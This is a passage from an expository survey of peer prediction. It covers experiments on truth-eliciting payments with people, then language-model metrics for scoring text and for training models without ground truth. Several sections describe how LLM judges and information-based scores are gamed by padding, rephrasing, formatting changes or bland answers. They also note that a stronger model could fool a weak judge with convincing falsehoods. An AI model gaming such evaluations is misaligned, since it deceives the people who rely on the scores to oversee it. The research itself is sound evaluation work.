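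In the laboratory experiment, claiming to know an invented item earned an average information score of −0.99 under the truth serum, and denying it earned 0.34. But when Weaver and Prelec scored the group that had only the bonus for claiming recognition, the lie earned 0.23 and the honest answer 0.08. They suggest that people in this group underestimated how much others would exaggerate, which made false claims surprisingly common. This is consistent with the theory, in which the truth serum rewards honesty only if other people are mostly honest.

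In another experiment, all 70 participants earned a bonus for claiming to recognize items. Those who had signed an oath to tell the truth claimed to know 52% of the invented items, while those scored with the Bayesian truth serum claimed to know 21%.

Weaver and Prelec also had 114 people vote on whether everyone in their group should donate $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency. When the vote was binding, 44% were in favour, compared with 76% when it was hypothetical. The hypothetical figure fell to 47% when the truth serum determined part of people's pay. Lehmann describes a similar experiment by Barrage and Lee (2010) in which the truth serum had a weaker effect. In that experiment, 40% voted for a real donation and 81% for a hypothetical one, which fell to 66% with the truth serum.

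### The payment or the promise

In most of these experiments, researchers told participants that honest answers would score higher, but not how the scoring worked. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and argues that it tests the effect of the promise instead of the truth serum. Anyone who believes the promise has a reason to be honest, even if the researchers never calculate a score. The promise is also not strictly true, because honest answers score highest only if the other participants are honest and the theory's assumptions hold.

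An experiment by Frank and colleagues (2017), which Lehmann also describes, supports this argument. They asked people online to flip coins and roll dice, and paid more for reports of heads and high numbers. The promise reduced the exaggeration, while showing people their scores added little. The truth serum itself gives no reason to report a coin flip honestly, because everyone knows how often a fair coin lands heads, and one person's flip gives no information about anyone else's.

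Weaver and Prelec tried to separate the two effects by showing 27 people only what each answer earned, with no explanation and no request for honesty. These people claimed to know 19% of the invented items, compared with 13% for people who had heard the promise. But their false claims became rarer as the survey went on, and over the last quarter of the items they made fewer than the flat-pay group.

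People can therefore learn from the payments alone. But the payments in this test came from the final scores of an earlier group that had mostly been honest. The 27 participants couldn't affect one another's payments, so the test doesn't show whether a group without guidance would become honest by itself.

John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) used the method on a more sensitive subject, asking psychologists in an anonymous survey whether they had engaged in ten questionable research practices. Some respondents received a link to Prelec's original paper and an assurance that the scoring rewarded truthful answers with donations to charity. Lehmann reports that this group admitted to slightly more of the practices. They were probably more honest, since people have little reason to confess to things they haven't done, but nobody could check. The survey also asked what share of offenders would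 admit to each practice. Lehmann objects that the researchers evidently expected some respondents to lie, in which case the truth serum no longer guarantees that honest answers earn the best expected score.

Later studies had mixed results. Lehmann cites a survey experiment by Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022) in which the truth serum made no difference to answers about health, well-being and language knowledge, although it made people slightly less likely to keep a pre-selected answer. Schoenegger (2023) found that the serum changed the answers to four of seven philosophical questions, but a follow-up with different questions found no effect.

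In the largest recent test, *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) asked 877 people how far they agreed with ten statements, such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups." They had published their prediction that the truth serum would make people admit to more unpopular views. Instead, agreement was lower under the truth serum, averaging about 23 on a scale from 10 to 50, compared with 25.0 under regular pay. Paying some participants a bonus halfway through, to show that the money was real, made no difference.

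Neville and Williams offer two explanations. People who knew an algorithm would judge their honesty may have tried harder to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Or some of the statements may not have been unpopular, in which case lower agreement could have been more honest. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the researchers didn't know the true answers, as they do with invented items.

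### When players can see the payments

In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues took the opposite approach to the intimidation method by showing participants the exact payments, telling them they were free to misreport, and testing their understanding with a quiz. Almost 2,000 online workers played children collecting sweets on Halloween. Each group visited one of two houses without knowing which. In house A, 20% of the sweets were M&M's and the rest gummy bears, while in house B 70% were M&M's. Each player privately received one sweet and reported its kind to a clown.

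The clown paid each player by comparing the report with other players' reports. In the simplest version, groups of three played 20 rounds, and one randomly chosen player served as the reference:

| Player's report | Reference player reports M&M's | Reference player reports gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| Gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

Honesty is an equilibrium and pays $0.91 per round on average, but each player gets $1.50 if everyone always reports M&M's. Players couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of the others' reports after each round. At the end they received $1 plus their average payment per round.

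A single report doesn't reveal a player's strategy, since someone who receives M&M's and reports them may be honest or may always give that answer. Gao and colleagues therefore fitted a hidden Markov model, in which each player follows one of a few unobserved strategies and occasionally switches. Each strategy consists of two probabilities: the chance of reporting M&M's after receiving M&M's, and the chance of reporting them after receiving gummy bears. In this version of the game, one fitted strategy had probabilities of 0.99 and 0.04, which is nearly perfect honesty, and another had 1.00 and 0.99, which is almost always reporting M&M's. They counted a game as having settled on an equilibrium when every player's most likely strategy matched it. A simpler method that compared the reports directly with each equilibrium gave almost the same results.

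Three other versions changed the payments to make uninformative play less attractive. Two of these used groups of four and Jurca and Faltings's approach, which rewards near-agreement instead of unanimity.

| Version | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all give the same answer | Games that settled on one answer | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on M&M's pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 46%, on M&M's | About 5% |
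| Both kinds of match pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36%, on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| Breaking a unanimous agreement pays | $0.91 | $0.80 | Not an equilibrium | None |
| Unanimity pays very little | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% | None |

One player who always gives the same report is enough to start leading others to report dishonestly. In the first version, if one of the other two players always reports M&M's and the other is honest, a player who receives gummy bears can expect to earn $1.04 by reporting M&M's and $0.60 by telling the truth.

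The payments for near-agreement prevented unanimity but didn't make players report honestly. When players could earn more by breaking a unanimous agreement, more than half used a strategy close to tossing a coin.

Gao and colleagues also paid 411 people a flat $0.90 per round. Two-thirds of them were honest throughout, compared with about 15% to 20% of players in the first, third and fourth versions. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when honesty takes no more effort than strategic play. Honesty took no effort in this game, which favours flat pay. The flat-pay participants also played alone, so they differed from the other players in more than how they were paid.

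Other experiments have found less coordination. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes report in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics* (2016) that Faltings, Pu and Tran (2014) found that simple payments could encourage effort and that workers didn't seem to settle on uninformative answers. Shnayder and colleagues suggest that the task's many possible answers made it harder for workers to agree on one. The Halloween game had only two possible answers, and players had at least 20 rounds with the same partners to settle on one.

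Peer-based pay can also increase effort when participants know how it works. Lehmann describes an experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2022) in which people guessed which of two boxes of marbles was the real one. They could draw a marble from the real box if they first did an extra unpaid task. The researchers paid one group through a version of the Bayesian market and explained the payments in full. In this market, answering yes means buying an asset whose value is the share of people who answer yes, and answering no means betting against it. The group paid this way did the extra task more often than people on flat pay, but less often than people paid for guessing correctly. Doing the task also improved their guesses.

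### Farmers, students and forecasters

People in the field may have stronger reasons to lie than players in a game. In *Paying for the Truth*, Roth and Rigol (2016) asked farmers in India to report on their neighbours, and told them the reports would help decide who won cash prizes. Without a payment for accuracy, the farmers lied in favour of family and friends. Some farmers earned money for reports that later checks confirmed, and others through peer-based payments. Both methods improved the reports to a similar degree. Using a model of the farmers' beliefs, Roth and Rigol also found that honest answers maximised expected earnings under Witkowski and Parkes's robust truth serum.

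This is better evidence for peer prediction than a rise in admissions, because the researchers could verify the reports. It also fits the Halloween results. The farmers already had a reason to lie, so paying for accuracy could make their reports more honest. Most of the Halloween players were honest until the payment gave them a reason to lie.

Lehmann also reports that Radanovic and colleagues used a version of the peer truth serum for peer grading in a real class, and that Timko and colleagues (2023) used one with online workers who answered questions about themselves. Both teams explained the basic features of the payment and found small but statistically significant improvements. It isn't clear how well the participants understood the mechanism.

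Some of the best results come from experiments where the reference was outside the group. Karger and colleagues (2021) gave 1,284 people ten forecasting tasks and paid some of them for predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasting. Lehmann reports that these participants were more accurate than people on flat pay, with no statistically significant difference from people paid according to the real outcomes. But the researchers scored the superforecasters against the real outcomes, so the participants couldn't all earn more by agreeing on an easy answer, as they could if they were predicting one another.

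Markets that pay traders according to the market's own closing price offer no such protection. In an experiment by Ahlstrom-Vij (2020), however, such a market estimated the share of black balls in an urn as accurately as an ordinary prediction market. Lehmann cautions that few participants passed the comprehension check, so they may not have noticed any difference between the two markets.

### Simulated classrooms

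Experiments with people have compared only a few mechanisms at a time. Shnayder and colleagues instead simulated how a large population of students would learn under each mechanism. They used the same peer assessments from online courses as *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* to estimate how graders' signals were related for each question.

Their method, replicator dynamics, comes from evolutionary biology. Each student uses a fixed strategy, such as being honest, always giving the same grade or merging two neighbouring grades. The share xₖ of students using strategy k then changes at the rate

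xₖ × (average payment for strategy k − average payment for everyone)

so strategies that pay better than average spread. Shnayder and colleagues started each simulation from 100 random mixtures of strategies and counted how many ended with everyone honest.

The restaurant example shows why mechanisms differ on this test. Suppose some diners are honest and the rest always report h. Under the method of Miller and colleagues with the logarithmic score, honest diners earn more only if at least about 80% of diners are already honest. Below that share, diners gradually stop reporting honestly. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, diners who always report h earn nothing on average, so the honest share grows from any starting point above zero.

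In the simulations too, the population often drifted towards uninformative reports under output agreement and the method of Miller and colleagues. In examples with two possible grades, this also happened often under the scheme of Jurca and Faltings, because the population could settle close to unanimity without reaching it. Correlated agreement led to honesty most reliably. A logarithmic version of the peer truth serum also did well in theory, but less well with three graders per piece of work, a realistic number for an online course.

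These results depend on treating the students' actual grades as honest signals. The simulated students also had no shared cue, such as an essay's length, to base their grades on. The model uses only average payments, so it leaves out luck.

Luck matters if the payments count towards a student's own grade. In the restaurant example, suppose an honest diner and one who always reports h each share 20 restaurants with a different honest peer. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, the diner who always reports h would finish ahead about 30% of the time.

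Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021) use the term "measurement integrity" for how well a mechanism's scores reflect the quality of each person's reports. In their simulations of peer grading, most published mechanisms did poorly by this standard, and those that did best were easy to manipulate. Adding a statistical model of how graders make mistakes improved both measurement integrity and resistance to manipulation in some cases.

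### Lehmann's verdict

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms and found limited and generally weak evidence that they make people more truthful. In the 2025 version of the review, Lehmann writes that using the mechanisms in science, policy or business "cannot be recommended *yet*". That version adds one favourable result, an experiment by Atanasov and colleagues (2025) on unlikely events, in which proxy scoring rules improved forecasts about as much as the Brier score did.

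Several of Lehmann's criticisms apply to the experiments above. Many pay a bonus only to the highest scorers, which changes the incentives the theory describes. In others, participants know too little for any incentive to help. Mandal and colleagues (2020), for instance, compared several payment schemes for forecasts and found no significant differences, but every group did worse than random guessing. Lehmann also argues that payment schemes should be compared with flat pay, since nobody can use a proper scoring rule when the truth is unavailable. Flat pay is a demanding standard because many people are honest without any incentive.

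Lehmann thinks the main obstacle is complexity, since a payment that people don't understand can't guide their behaviour. Lehmann recommends simpler mechanisms, and one candidate is choice-matching, which pairs the unverifiable question with one that can be scored. Participants earn money for their own score on the second question and for the scores of people who gave the same answer to the first.

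This method is easier to explain than the truth serum, but it works only if participants expect the two answers to be related. Zawojska and Krawczyk (2022) used it to ask Warsaw residents what they would pay for new solar panels, and the second question was a decision about donating to reforestation. Only 54% of participants thought that people who would pay more for the panels would also give more to reforestation, and 25% thought the opposite.

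## Scoring written answers with language models (2024–2025)

Diners and essay graders express most of their views in writing, but the mechanisms described so far need a number or a choice from a short list. An organiser can't count how often two reports occur together if nobody writes the same report twice. The truth serum doesn't help either, because nobody can give a probability for every paragraph a peer might write. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) removed this limit by using a language model to estimate how probable one text is given another.

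### Predicting one review from another

Their generative peer prediction mechanism is the method of Miller and colleagues with a language model in place of the common prior. A reviewer's score is

ln Pr(peer's review | this reviewer's review)

The organiser calculates it in three steps:

1. The organiser puts the first review into a prompt that asks the model for a second review of the same paper.
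2. Instead of letting the model write, the organiser feeds in the peer's actual review and reads off the probability that the model gives to each successive token (a word or part of a word).
3. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole review, and its logarithm is the score.

If the peer complains that a proof rests on an unrealistic assumption, a review that makes the same complaint raises the probability that the language model assigns to the peer's words, but a review that only praises the topic does not.

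Reviews can also resemble each other in style, regardless of their quality. Lu and colleagues therefore first have a language model rewrite every review in a standard format. They also give a version of their method for commercial models that don't provide token probabilities. It splits the peer's review into separate judgements, asks the model to rate from −3 to 3 how far the first review supports each one, and adds up the ratings.

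A review that merely restates the paper's abstract still helps to predict the peer's review, because it gives away the topic. A second mechanism deals with this by adding the abstract to the prompt:

ln Pr(peer's review | this reviewer's review, abstract)

The model can now predict anything that follows from the abstract alone, so a reviewer who only repeats the abstract scores no higher than one who writes nothing useful. Reviewers who read the paper carefully keep their full advantage over those who only skim it.

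The guarantee depends on how accurate the model is. If its predictions have an expected logarithmic score within ε of the best possible, and the peer is careful and honest, a reviewer can gain at most ε by lying. Careful reading is guaranteed to earn more than skimming only if it reveals more than ε of extra information about the peer's review. Lu and colleagues call this accuracy assumption strong, and small errors add up over a long text. An average loss of 0.01 per token comes to 3 points over a 300-token review, about as much as the smallest difference in the table below.

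The mechanism also shares a weakness with the 2005 method. A bland two-sentence review is far more probable than a detailed one, so reviewers who all agreed to write bland reviews would score higher than honest reviewers.

Lu and colleagues tested the scores on 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2020, a machine learning conference, and on Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants. Average scores fell when they swapped a review for one of a different paper or restaurant, and when they deleted every other sentence. They then replaced human reviews of ICLR papers with reviews that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote from the whole paper. The last column of the table is estimated from the averages and standard deviations they report, on the assumption that score differences are normally distributed.

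| Replacement | Abstract in the prompt | Average drop in score | Chance that the human review scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 10.0 | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 9.2 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | No | 2.9 | 56% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 5.4 | 64% |

Including the abstract made it easier to tell human reviews from AI ones, as the theory predicts. But a single comparison is still unreliable, so a reviewer would need many scores before the payments reflected their effort. The test also depends on the human reviews being better than the AI ones, which is a less safe assumption for today's models than for GPT-4.

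### GEM and pointwise mutual information

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, adapted this score to measure the quality of a text. Their metric, GEM, subtracts what the model could have predicted without the candidate's review:

GEM = ln Pr(reference | candidate) − ln Pr(reference)

The reference is another review of the same paper, and it doesn't have to be especially good. The difference is called pointwise mutual information, and its average is the Shannon information from the earlier section on mutual information payments. In the restaurant example, it is 0.09 when both diners report h, 0.28 when both report l, and −0.19 when they disagree. Its average is 0.015 when diners are honest. Subtracting the second term doesn't affect the candidate's incentives, but it removes the benefit of a bland reference, which is easy to predict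 with or without the candidate's review. A variant, GEM-S, includes the abstract in both terms.

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues compared GEM with human judgement on about 180 student reviews of classmates' project proposals. An instructor had graded each review A, B or C. The correlation with these grades was 0.43 for GEM and 0.48 for GEM-S. An LLM judge, a language model asked directly to rate each review, did slightly better at 0.54. Older metrics that compare wording did much worse, and some had negative correlations.

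The LLM judge was much easier to fool. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues altered human reviews of 300 ICLR papers and measured the change in score in standard deviations. The score should fall after the first three changes in the table, which remove information, and shouldn't rise after the last three, which add none.

| Change to the review | LLM judge (GPT-4o) | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
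| Delete every other sentence and have GPT-4o fill the gaps | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| Replace it with an AI review based only on the abstract | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| Rephrase it with GPT-4o | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Rephrase it with Llama 3.1 | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Add meaningless sentences | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

The judge gave higher scores to reviews by a model that hadn't read the paper than to reviews by people who presumably had.

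GEM's resistance to rephrasing and padding depends partly on the model that rewrites the reviews beforehand. The results above used GPT-4o for this step. With Llama 3.2 instead, GEM's correlation with the instructor's grades fell to 0.27, rephrasing with Llama 3.1 raised the GEM score by 0.12 standard deviations, and padding raised it by 0.14. Both increases were slightly larger than those in the judge's score.

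GEM has the same kind of theoretical guarantee as the mechanism of Lu and colleagues. If one candidate's reviews are a noisier version of another's, the noisier ones can't score more than ε higher on average, given enough data. This is only useful if ε is small, but in *PromptNCE*, Woodrow and Piech (2026) compared language models' estimates with frequencies from human data and found large errors. One test used a word-association experiment, in which the pointwise mutual information between "shove" and "push" depends on how often people answer "push" to "shove" and how often they answer it to any word. When Woodrow and Piech asked a model ten times how likely each answer was, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.86 with each other but only about 0.43 with the human data. The errors were therefore mostly systematic, so averaging more estimates wouldn't remove them. The models were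 also poor at judging how common each answer was overall, which affects the second term of the GEM formula.

Woodrow and Piech also had a teacher summarise what each of 100 programming students understood, and scored the summaries by how well they predicted the student's code. With a small Llama model, GEM ranked the teacher's summary above a generic one in 27% of comparisons, when guessing would give 50%. Their own method has a model choose the student's code from several candidates, with "other" as an option, and got 88% right. GEM worked on conference reviews with a model of the same size, so success on one kind of text doesn't guarantee success on another.

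Even an accurate estimate depends on what the organiser conditions on. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues used GEM to compare 20 language models as reviewers, and several scored above the average human. When they also conditioned on the strengths and weaknesses that each paper's authors had stated, the human reviewers came out ahead. The researchers suggest that models repeat the limitations that authors admit to, while human reviewers don't. They also warn that if all the reference reviews came from GPT-4o, GPT-4o would probably get the highest score. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, which the next section discusses, uses a related score to train models.

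### Asking whether two texts share a source

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, ask the model an easier question: do these two texts come from the same source? The organiser shows the model some real pairs, such as two summaries of one article, and some shuffled pairs, such as summaries of different articles. The score is

share of real pairs accepted + share of shuffled pairs rejected − 1

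If the texts were restaurant ratings and the model answered yes whenever two of them matched, the score would be 0.08, the total variation measure of mutual information, which correlated agreement also pays honest diners. The language model decides whether two texts match, as the sign rule does for ratings. It only needs to answer yes or no, so the method works with any commercial model.

With enough pairs, a model that makes mistakes can only underestimate the total variation, but a writer can still exploit the underestimate. If the true value is 0.8 and the model detects only 0.6, a writer who makes the overlap easier to notice could gain up to 0.2 without adding any information. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) give a general limit on manipulation in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*. If an estimate of mutual information is always within ε of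 the true value, manipulation can raise the average score by at most 2ε, because the estimate may be ε too low for the original text and ε too high for the altered one. They caution that ε has to cover every possible manipulation, including ones that produce text unlike anything the model handles well.

Robertson and Koyejo prefer total variation to Shannon information because a limited sample restricts how much Shannon information an organiser can establish, but barely restricts total variation. Suppose an organiser has 300 pairs of texts, knows nothing about how people write, and wants a figure that the true information almost certainly exceeds. If no text appears twice, the sample is consistent with an unlimited variety of texts, but also with only a few million equally likely ones, and the figure has to be safe in both cases. With 300 pairs, that limits it to about 15 units of Shannon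 information, and each further unit takes about 1.6 times as many pairs. GEM can report more Shannon information than this only by relying on the language model's probabilities. For total variation, which can never exceed 1, the sample sets a limit of almost exactly 1.

The tests covered ten tasks, including translation, summaries and reviews of ICLR papers. GPT-4o-mini wrote about 30 responses to each source, some faithful and others lazy or deliberately misleading. It also served as both the model that compared sources and an LLM judge. The same-source score clearly separated good responses from bad ones on all ten tasks. The judge did so on nine tasks when it could see the source. Without the source, it did so on only four and rated the bad responses higher on three others.

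Robertson and Koyejo then disguised summaries of Reddit posts in four ways without changing their meaning. The table shows how often each method scored a pair of faithful summaries higher than a pair with one faithful and one bad summary. Guessing would give 50%.

| Change to the summaries | Same-source score | Shannon information | Lu and colleagues' score | LLM judge with the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
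| None | 77% | 69% | 64% | 66% |
| Alternating upper and lower case | 71% | 62% | 56% | 60% |
| New formatting and tags | 75% | 58% | 58% | 67% |
| Padding | 76% | 61% | 60% | 65% |
| Short codes at regular intervals | 71% | 55% | 61% | 54% |

The same-source score was the most robust, but all four changes raised its average, by 0.03 to 0.11. The tags and codes depended on the context, so they may have given related summaries something new in common. But changing the case of letters adds no information, so the 0.07 rise it caused must reflect the model's errors.

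A more serious weakness is that a text can clearly come from a source and still misrepresent it. Faithful ICLR reviews had an average same-source score of 0.90, while lazy reviews and reviews that misreported the paper's results both averaged 0.89. Reviews by real ICLR reviewers scored 0.82. On news articles, summaries with an invented conspiracy theory scored 0.62, almost as high as human-written summaries at 0.64. The LLM judge did far worse on these, giving the conspiracy summaries 0.70 and the human-written ones 0.23 even though it could see the article. Robertson and Koyejo say that their score measures information shared with peers, not correctness. They also haven't tested writers who pack in as many details from the source as possible, useful or not.

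Checking smaller pieces of text may help. Xu, Lu and colleagues split the reference into separate statements and ask a model which of them the candidate supports. They then subtract the candidate's support for statements from an unrelated reference, so general remarks that fit any paper add nothing to the score. This metric was the hardest to manipulate overall on seven datasets of reviews, summaries and answers to questions. LLM judges again agreed best with human ratings but were vulnerable to manipulation.

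### Labels copied from an AI

Language models also make it easier to cheat on multiple-choice tasks. A worker asked to judge whether a comment is toxic can paste it into a chatbot and copy the answer, and a one-word label has no writing style that would reveal the copying. The chatbot's answer is a shared cue, like the tablecloths in the restaurant example, so ordinary peer prediction may pay more for copying it than for honest work.

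Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, adapt correlated agreement to prevent this:

1. The organiser asks a language model to label the tasks.
2. The organiser groups the tasks by the model's label.
3. Each worker earns a point for agreeing with a peer on a shared task, and loses one if their answer on that task agrees with the peer's answer on a different task from the same group.

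With more than two labels, the sign rule decides which answers count as agreeing, separately for each group.

A restaurant site could do the same by comparing restaurants with white tablecloths only to one another. Diners who rate by tablecloth would then give matching ratings within a group, whether they rated the same restaurant or different ones, and earn 1 − 1 = 0 instead of 0.5. Honest diners would still earn 0.08 if tablecloths have nothing to do with quality.

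AI labels are harder to cancel out because a model doesn't always give the same answer twice. Suppose a model's usual answer is yes on half the tasks and no on the rest, but each time it is asked there is a 10% chance it gives the opposite answer. Two workers who copy from it separately earn 0.32 under ordinary correlated agreement. If the organiser conditions on a third answer from the same model, they still earn 0.12, because that answer doesn't fully reveal the model's usual one.

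Zhang, Pang and colleagues prove two guarantees. Under the first, no strategy pays much more than honest work if the organiser's labels account for almost all the correlation between copied answers, and between copied answers and the truth. The possible gain grows with the correlation that remains. The second guarantee covers only workers who answer some tasks honestly and copy or guess on the rest. It requires honest workers to agree with each other, after conditioning on the organiser's labels, more than copied answers agree with each other or with honest ones. This guarantee doesn't cover someone who forms an opinion and then mixes it with the AI's, for example by answering "toxic" if either says so.

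They checked these conditions on 3,459 social media comments that workers had labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic, and on 10,461 comparisons between pairs of AI answers. Five language models supplied the copied labels. The condition for the first guarantee generally failed, because some correlation remained even when the organiser and the cheaters used the same model. The condition for the second held when the organiser and the cheaters used the same model, but not always when they used different ones. In the comparisons of AI answers, GPT-4's labels had more in common with experts' labels than two experts' labels had with each other. Conditioning on a separate set of GPT-4 labels reversed this.

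To test detection, Zhang, Pang and colleagues replaced some real workers with simulated cheaters, who either copied GPT-4, answered at random, or nearly always gave the most common label. Each type made up as much as a fifth of the workforce. The table gives the chance that a real worker scored higher than a cheater, with the figure for the worst tenth of the simulated workforces in brackets. The statistical model treats the true labels as unknown and estimates each worker's error rates.

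| Task | Output agreement | Correlated agreement | Statistical model of errors | Conditioned on AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 66% (45%) | 84% (75%) | 81% (70%) | 85% (81%) |
| Offensive comments | 80% (68%) | 92% (88%) | 89% (82%) | 94% (91%) |
| Toxic comments | 60% (40%) | 89% (83%) | 85% (79%) | 91% (87%) |
| Comparing AI answers | 65% (40%) | 70% (43%) | 68% (41%) | 85% (77%) |

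Conditioning made little difference for the social media comments but a large one for the comparisons of AI answers, where the other methods sometimes ranked cheaters above real workers. AI labels for half the tasks were usually enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement. If the organiser doesn't know which model the cheaters use, Zhang, Pang and colleagues suggest calculating the score with several models and taking the lowest.

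The simulated cheaters all copied from a single model. When cheaters are rare or use many different models, their answers stand out from everyone else's, and Zhang, Pang and colleagues say that the older statistical model works well. They also note that the method assumes human judgement is the standard. If AI labels are more accurate than human ones, the agreement that remains among people after conditioning may reflect shared mistakes, which the score would reward.

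## Evaluating and training language models by peer prediction (2025–2026)

Peer-based payments can make people more honest only if they understand the payments and care about them. Training a language model doesn't require this, because the training itself makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used peer prediction both to compare language models and to train one. They wanted a score that stays reliable even when a much weaker model calculates it, because a model more capable than anyone available to check it could fool an LLM judge with convincing falsehoods.

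### Expert, source and target

Their score comes from a mechanism that Schoenebeck and Yu (2023), in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*, designed for three people and a single question. Suppose three diners have eaten at the same restaurant. One acts as the expert, and the other two become the source and the target:

1. The source and the target each report their meal.
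2. The expert forecasts the target's report.
3. The expert sees the source's report and makes a second forecast.
4. The organiser applies the logarithmic score to both forecasts, with the target's report as the outcome. The expert receives the sum of the two scores. The source receives the second score minus three times the first. The target receives nothing.

The organiser chooses the source and the target at random after both have reported, so each has a reason to be honest.

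Suppose the expert had a good meal and so gives the target a 71% chance of reporting h. The source then reports a bad meal, and the expert lowers the forecast to 59%. If the target reports l, the expert's score improves from −1.24 to −0.88. A source who had a bad meal expects the revised forecast to score −0.68 on average after an honest report and −0.74 after a false one, so the source does better by reporting honestly.

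The source can't affect the first forecast, so subtracting any multiple of that forecast's score doesn't change the source's incentives. Schoenebeck and Yu chose a multiple of three because the payments to all three people then add up to twice the improvement in the forecast. On average, this total is twice the mutual information between the source's and target's reports, given what the expert already knows, and altering reports can't raise it. Honest diners together receive about 0.024 on average, while a group that always reports h receives zero. Honesty is a strict equilibrium, and its total payment is higher than that of any other equilibrium except those that only relabel the reports.

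The three people must have a common prior, but the organiser doesn't need to know it. They can have different tastes, as long as each possible report from the source would sometimes lead the expert to a different forecast. The organiser doesn't need a batch of similar tasks either, which helps when participants know something about a particular task. In an example from Schoenebeck and Yu, a reviewer likes a paper on an unpopular topic. A mechanism that learns from all papers would misjudge how likely other reviewers are to agree, but an expert can take the topic into account.

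Schoenebeck and Yu also give a version that pays the target for the improvement in the forecast. This works with the logarithmic score because the source's report raises the log-probability of the target's report by as much as the target's report raises that of the source's. The target therefore does best by giving the report that would best predict the source's. The Brier score lacks this symmetry, and in one of their examples that uses it, a target earns 0.099 by misreporting one signal and 0.088 by being honest. They show that the Bayesian truth serum is a special case of the version that pays the target.

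### Replacing the diners with models

Qiu and colleagues use one group of language models as participants, who take turns as source and target, and another as experts. A participant's score for its answer to a question is the sum, over all targets and experts, of

ln Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − ln Pr(target's answer)

This is the pointwise mutual information that GEM uses to score reviews. The prompt for the first term shows the expert three earlier questions with the source's and target's answers to each, followed by the new question and the source's answer. The prompt for the second term leaves out all the source's answers.

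In the paper's illustration, three models called Eve, Ruth and Grace answer a question about when a rule of evidence doesn't apply in court. The log-probability of Ruth's answer is −309.0 without Eve's answer and −325.4 with it, so Eve loses 16.4 points. The full scores are:

| Answer to be predicted | Points for Eve | Points for Ruth | Points for Grace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eve's | 4.7 | 4.2 | 8.2 |
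| Ruth's | −16.4 | 15.9 | 1.3 |
| Grace's | −5.0 | 14.8 | 24.3 |
| Total | −16.7 | 34.9 | 33.8 |

Grace chose "all of the above", which appears to be the right answer, but Ruth scored slightly higher with one of the individual options. The totals also include points for helping to predict one's own answer. Those points favour long or unusual answers, since an answer that was unlikely beforehand gains most from being shown to the expert. The proofs leave out these self-predictions, and without them Ruth would lead Grace by 19.0 to 9.5.

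The method is based on the idea that someone who knows more can predict the answers of people who know less, but not the reverse. In a talk about the work, Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle about a circle of radius 1 that rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The small circle turns four times, but most people say three. Someone who knows the answer is four can guess that others will say three, while those who say three don't expect anyone to say four.

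In the actual method, however, participants don't make such predictions but only answer the question, and the expert has to work out what each answer implies about the others. If everyone else says three, a source that also says three may help a weak expert more than one that says four. A related problem, acknowledged in the talk, is that a participant has no incentive to reveal something it believes nobody else knows. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large, varied group, so that no participant can be sure it is the only one with the information, but they describe such remedies as "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

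### The two theorems

According to Qiu and colleagues' first theorem, if all participants and experts have a common prior, then honest answers from the participants and honest forecasts from the experts are an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher payoff.

For participants, the claim again follows from the data-processing inequality. For experts, the second part of the claim is wrong. An expert's score is the sum of the logarithmic scores of its two forecasts, which is highest when answers are easy to predict. If all participants always gave the same answer, each expert would score zero, the maximum, while honest answers would give it a negative score.

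Schoenebeck and Yu's factor of three offsets this in the group's total, but Qiu and colleagues reduced it to one to make the scores more stable. With that change, the three diners' total score would average −1.24 if they were honest and zero if the source and target always reported h. The flaw didn't affect the experiments, because the experts weren't trained. It would matter if experts and participants learned together and could influence each other. The talk lists training all three roles together as future work.

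The second theorem drops the common prior, which is implausible for models trained on different data. It makes three other assumptions:

1. The priors of all participants and experts are independent draws from the same population of possible priors.
2. There is a limit, L₀, on how far any two of these priors can differ in the log-probability they give to an answer.
3. There is also a limit on how much one participant's answer can reveal about another's.

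If there are enough participants and experts, then with probability at least 1 − δ, no participant can expect to gain more than ε by lying when the others are honest. The theorem applies to a slightly different score, which averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms.

"Enough" can be a lot. One term in the required number is

(16L₀ / ε²) × ln(L₀ / ε² + 1/δ)

Qiu and colleagues give the example of a four-option multiple-choice question where nobody gives any option less than a 1% chance. L₀ is then at most ln(0.97/0.01) ≈ 4.6. With δ at 5% and ε at 0.5, the term comes to about 1,070. A gain of 0.5 would still be large, because an answer carries at most ln 4 ≈ 1.39 units of information. This is a worst-case bound, but the main experiments used at most 16 participants and often only one expert. The experts were also much weaker than the participants, so it is hard to regard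 the two groups' priors as draws from the same population.

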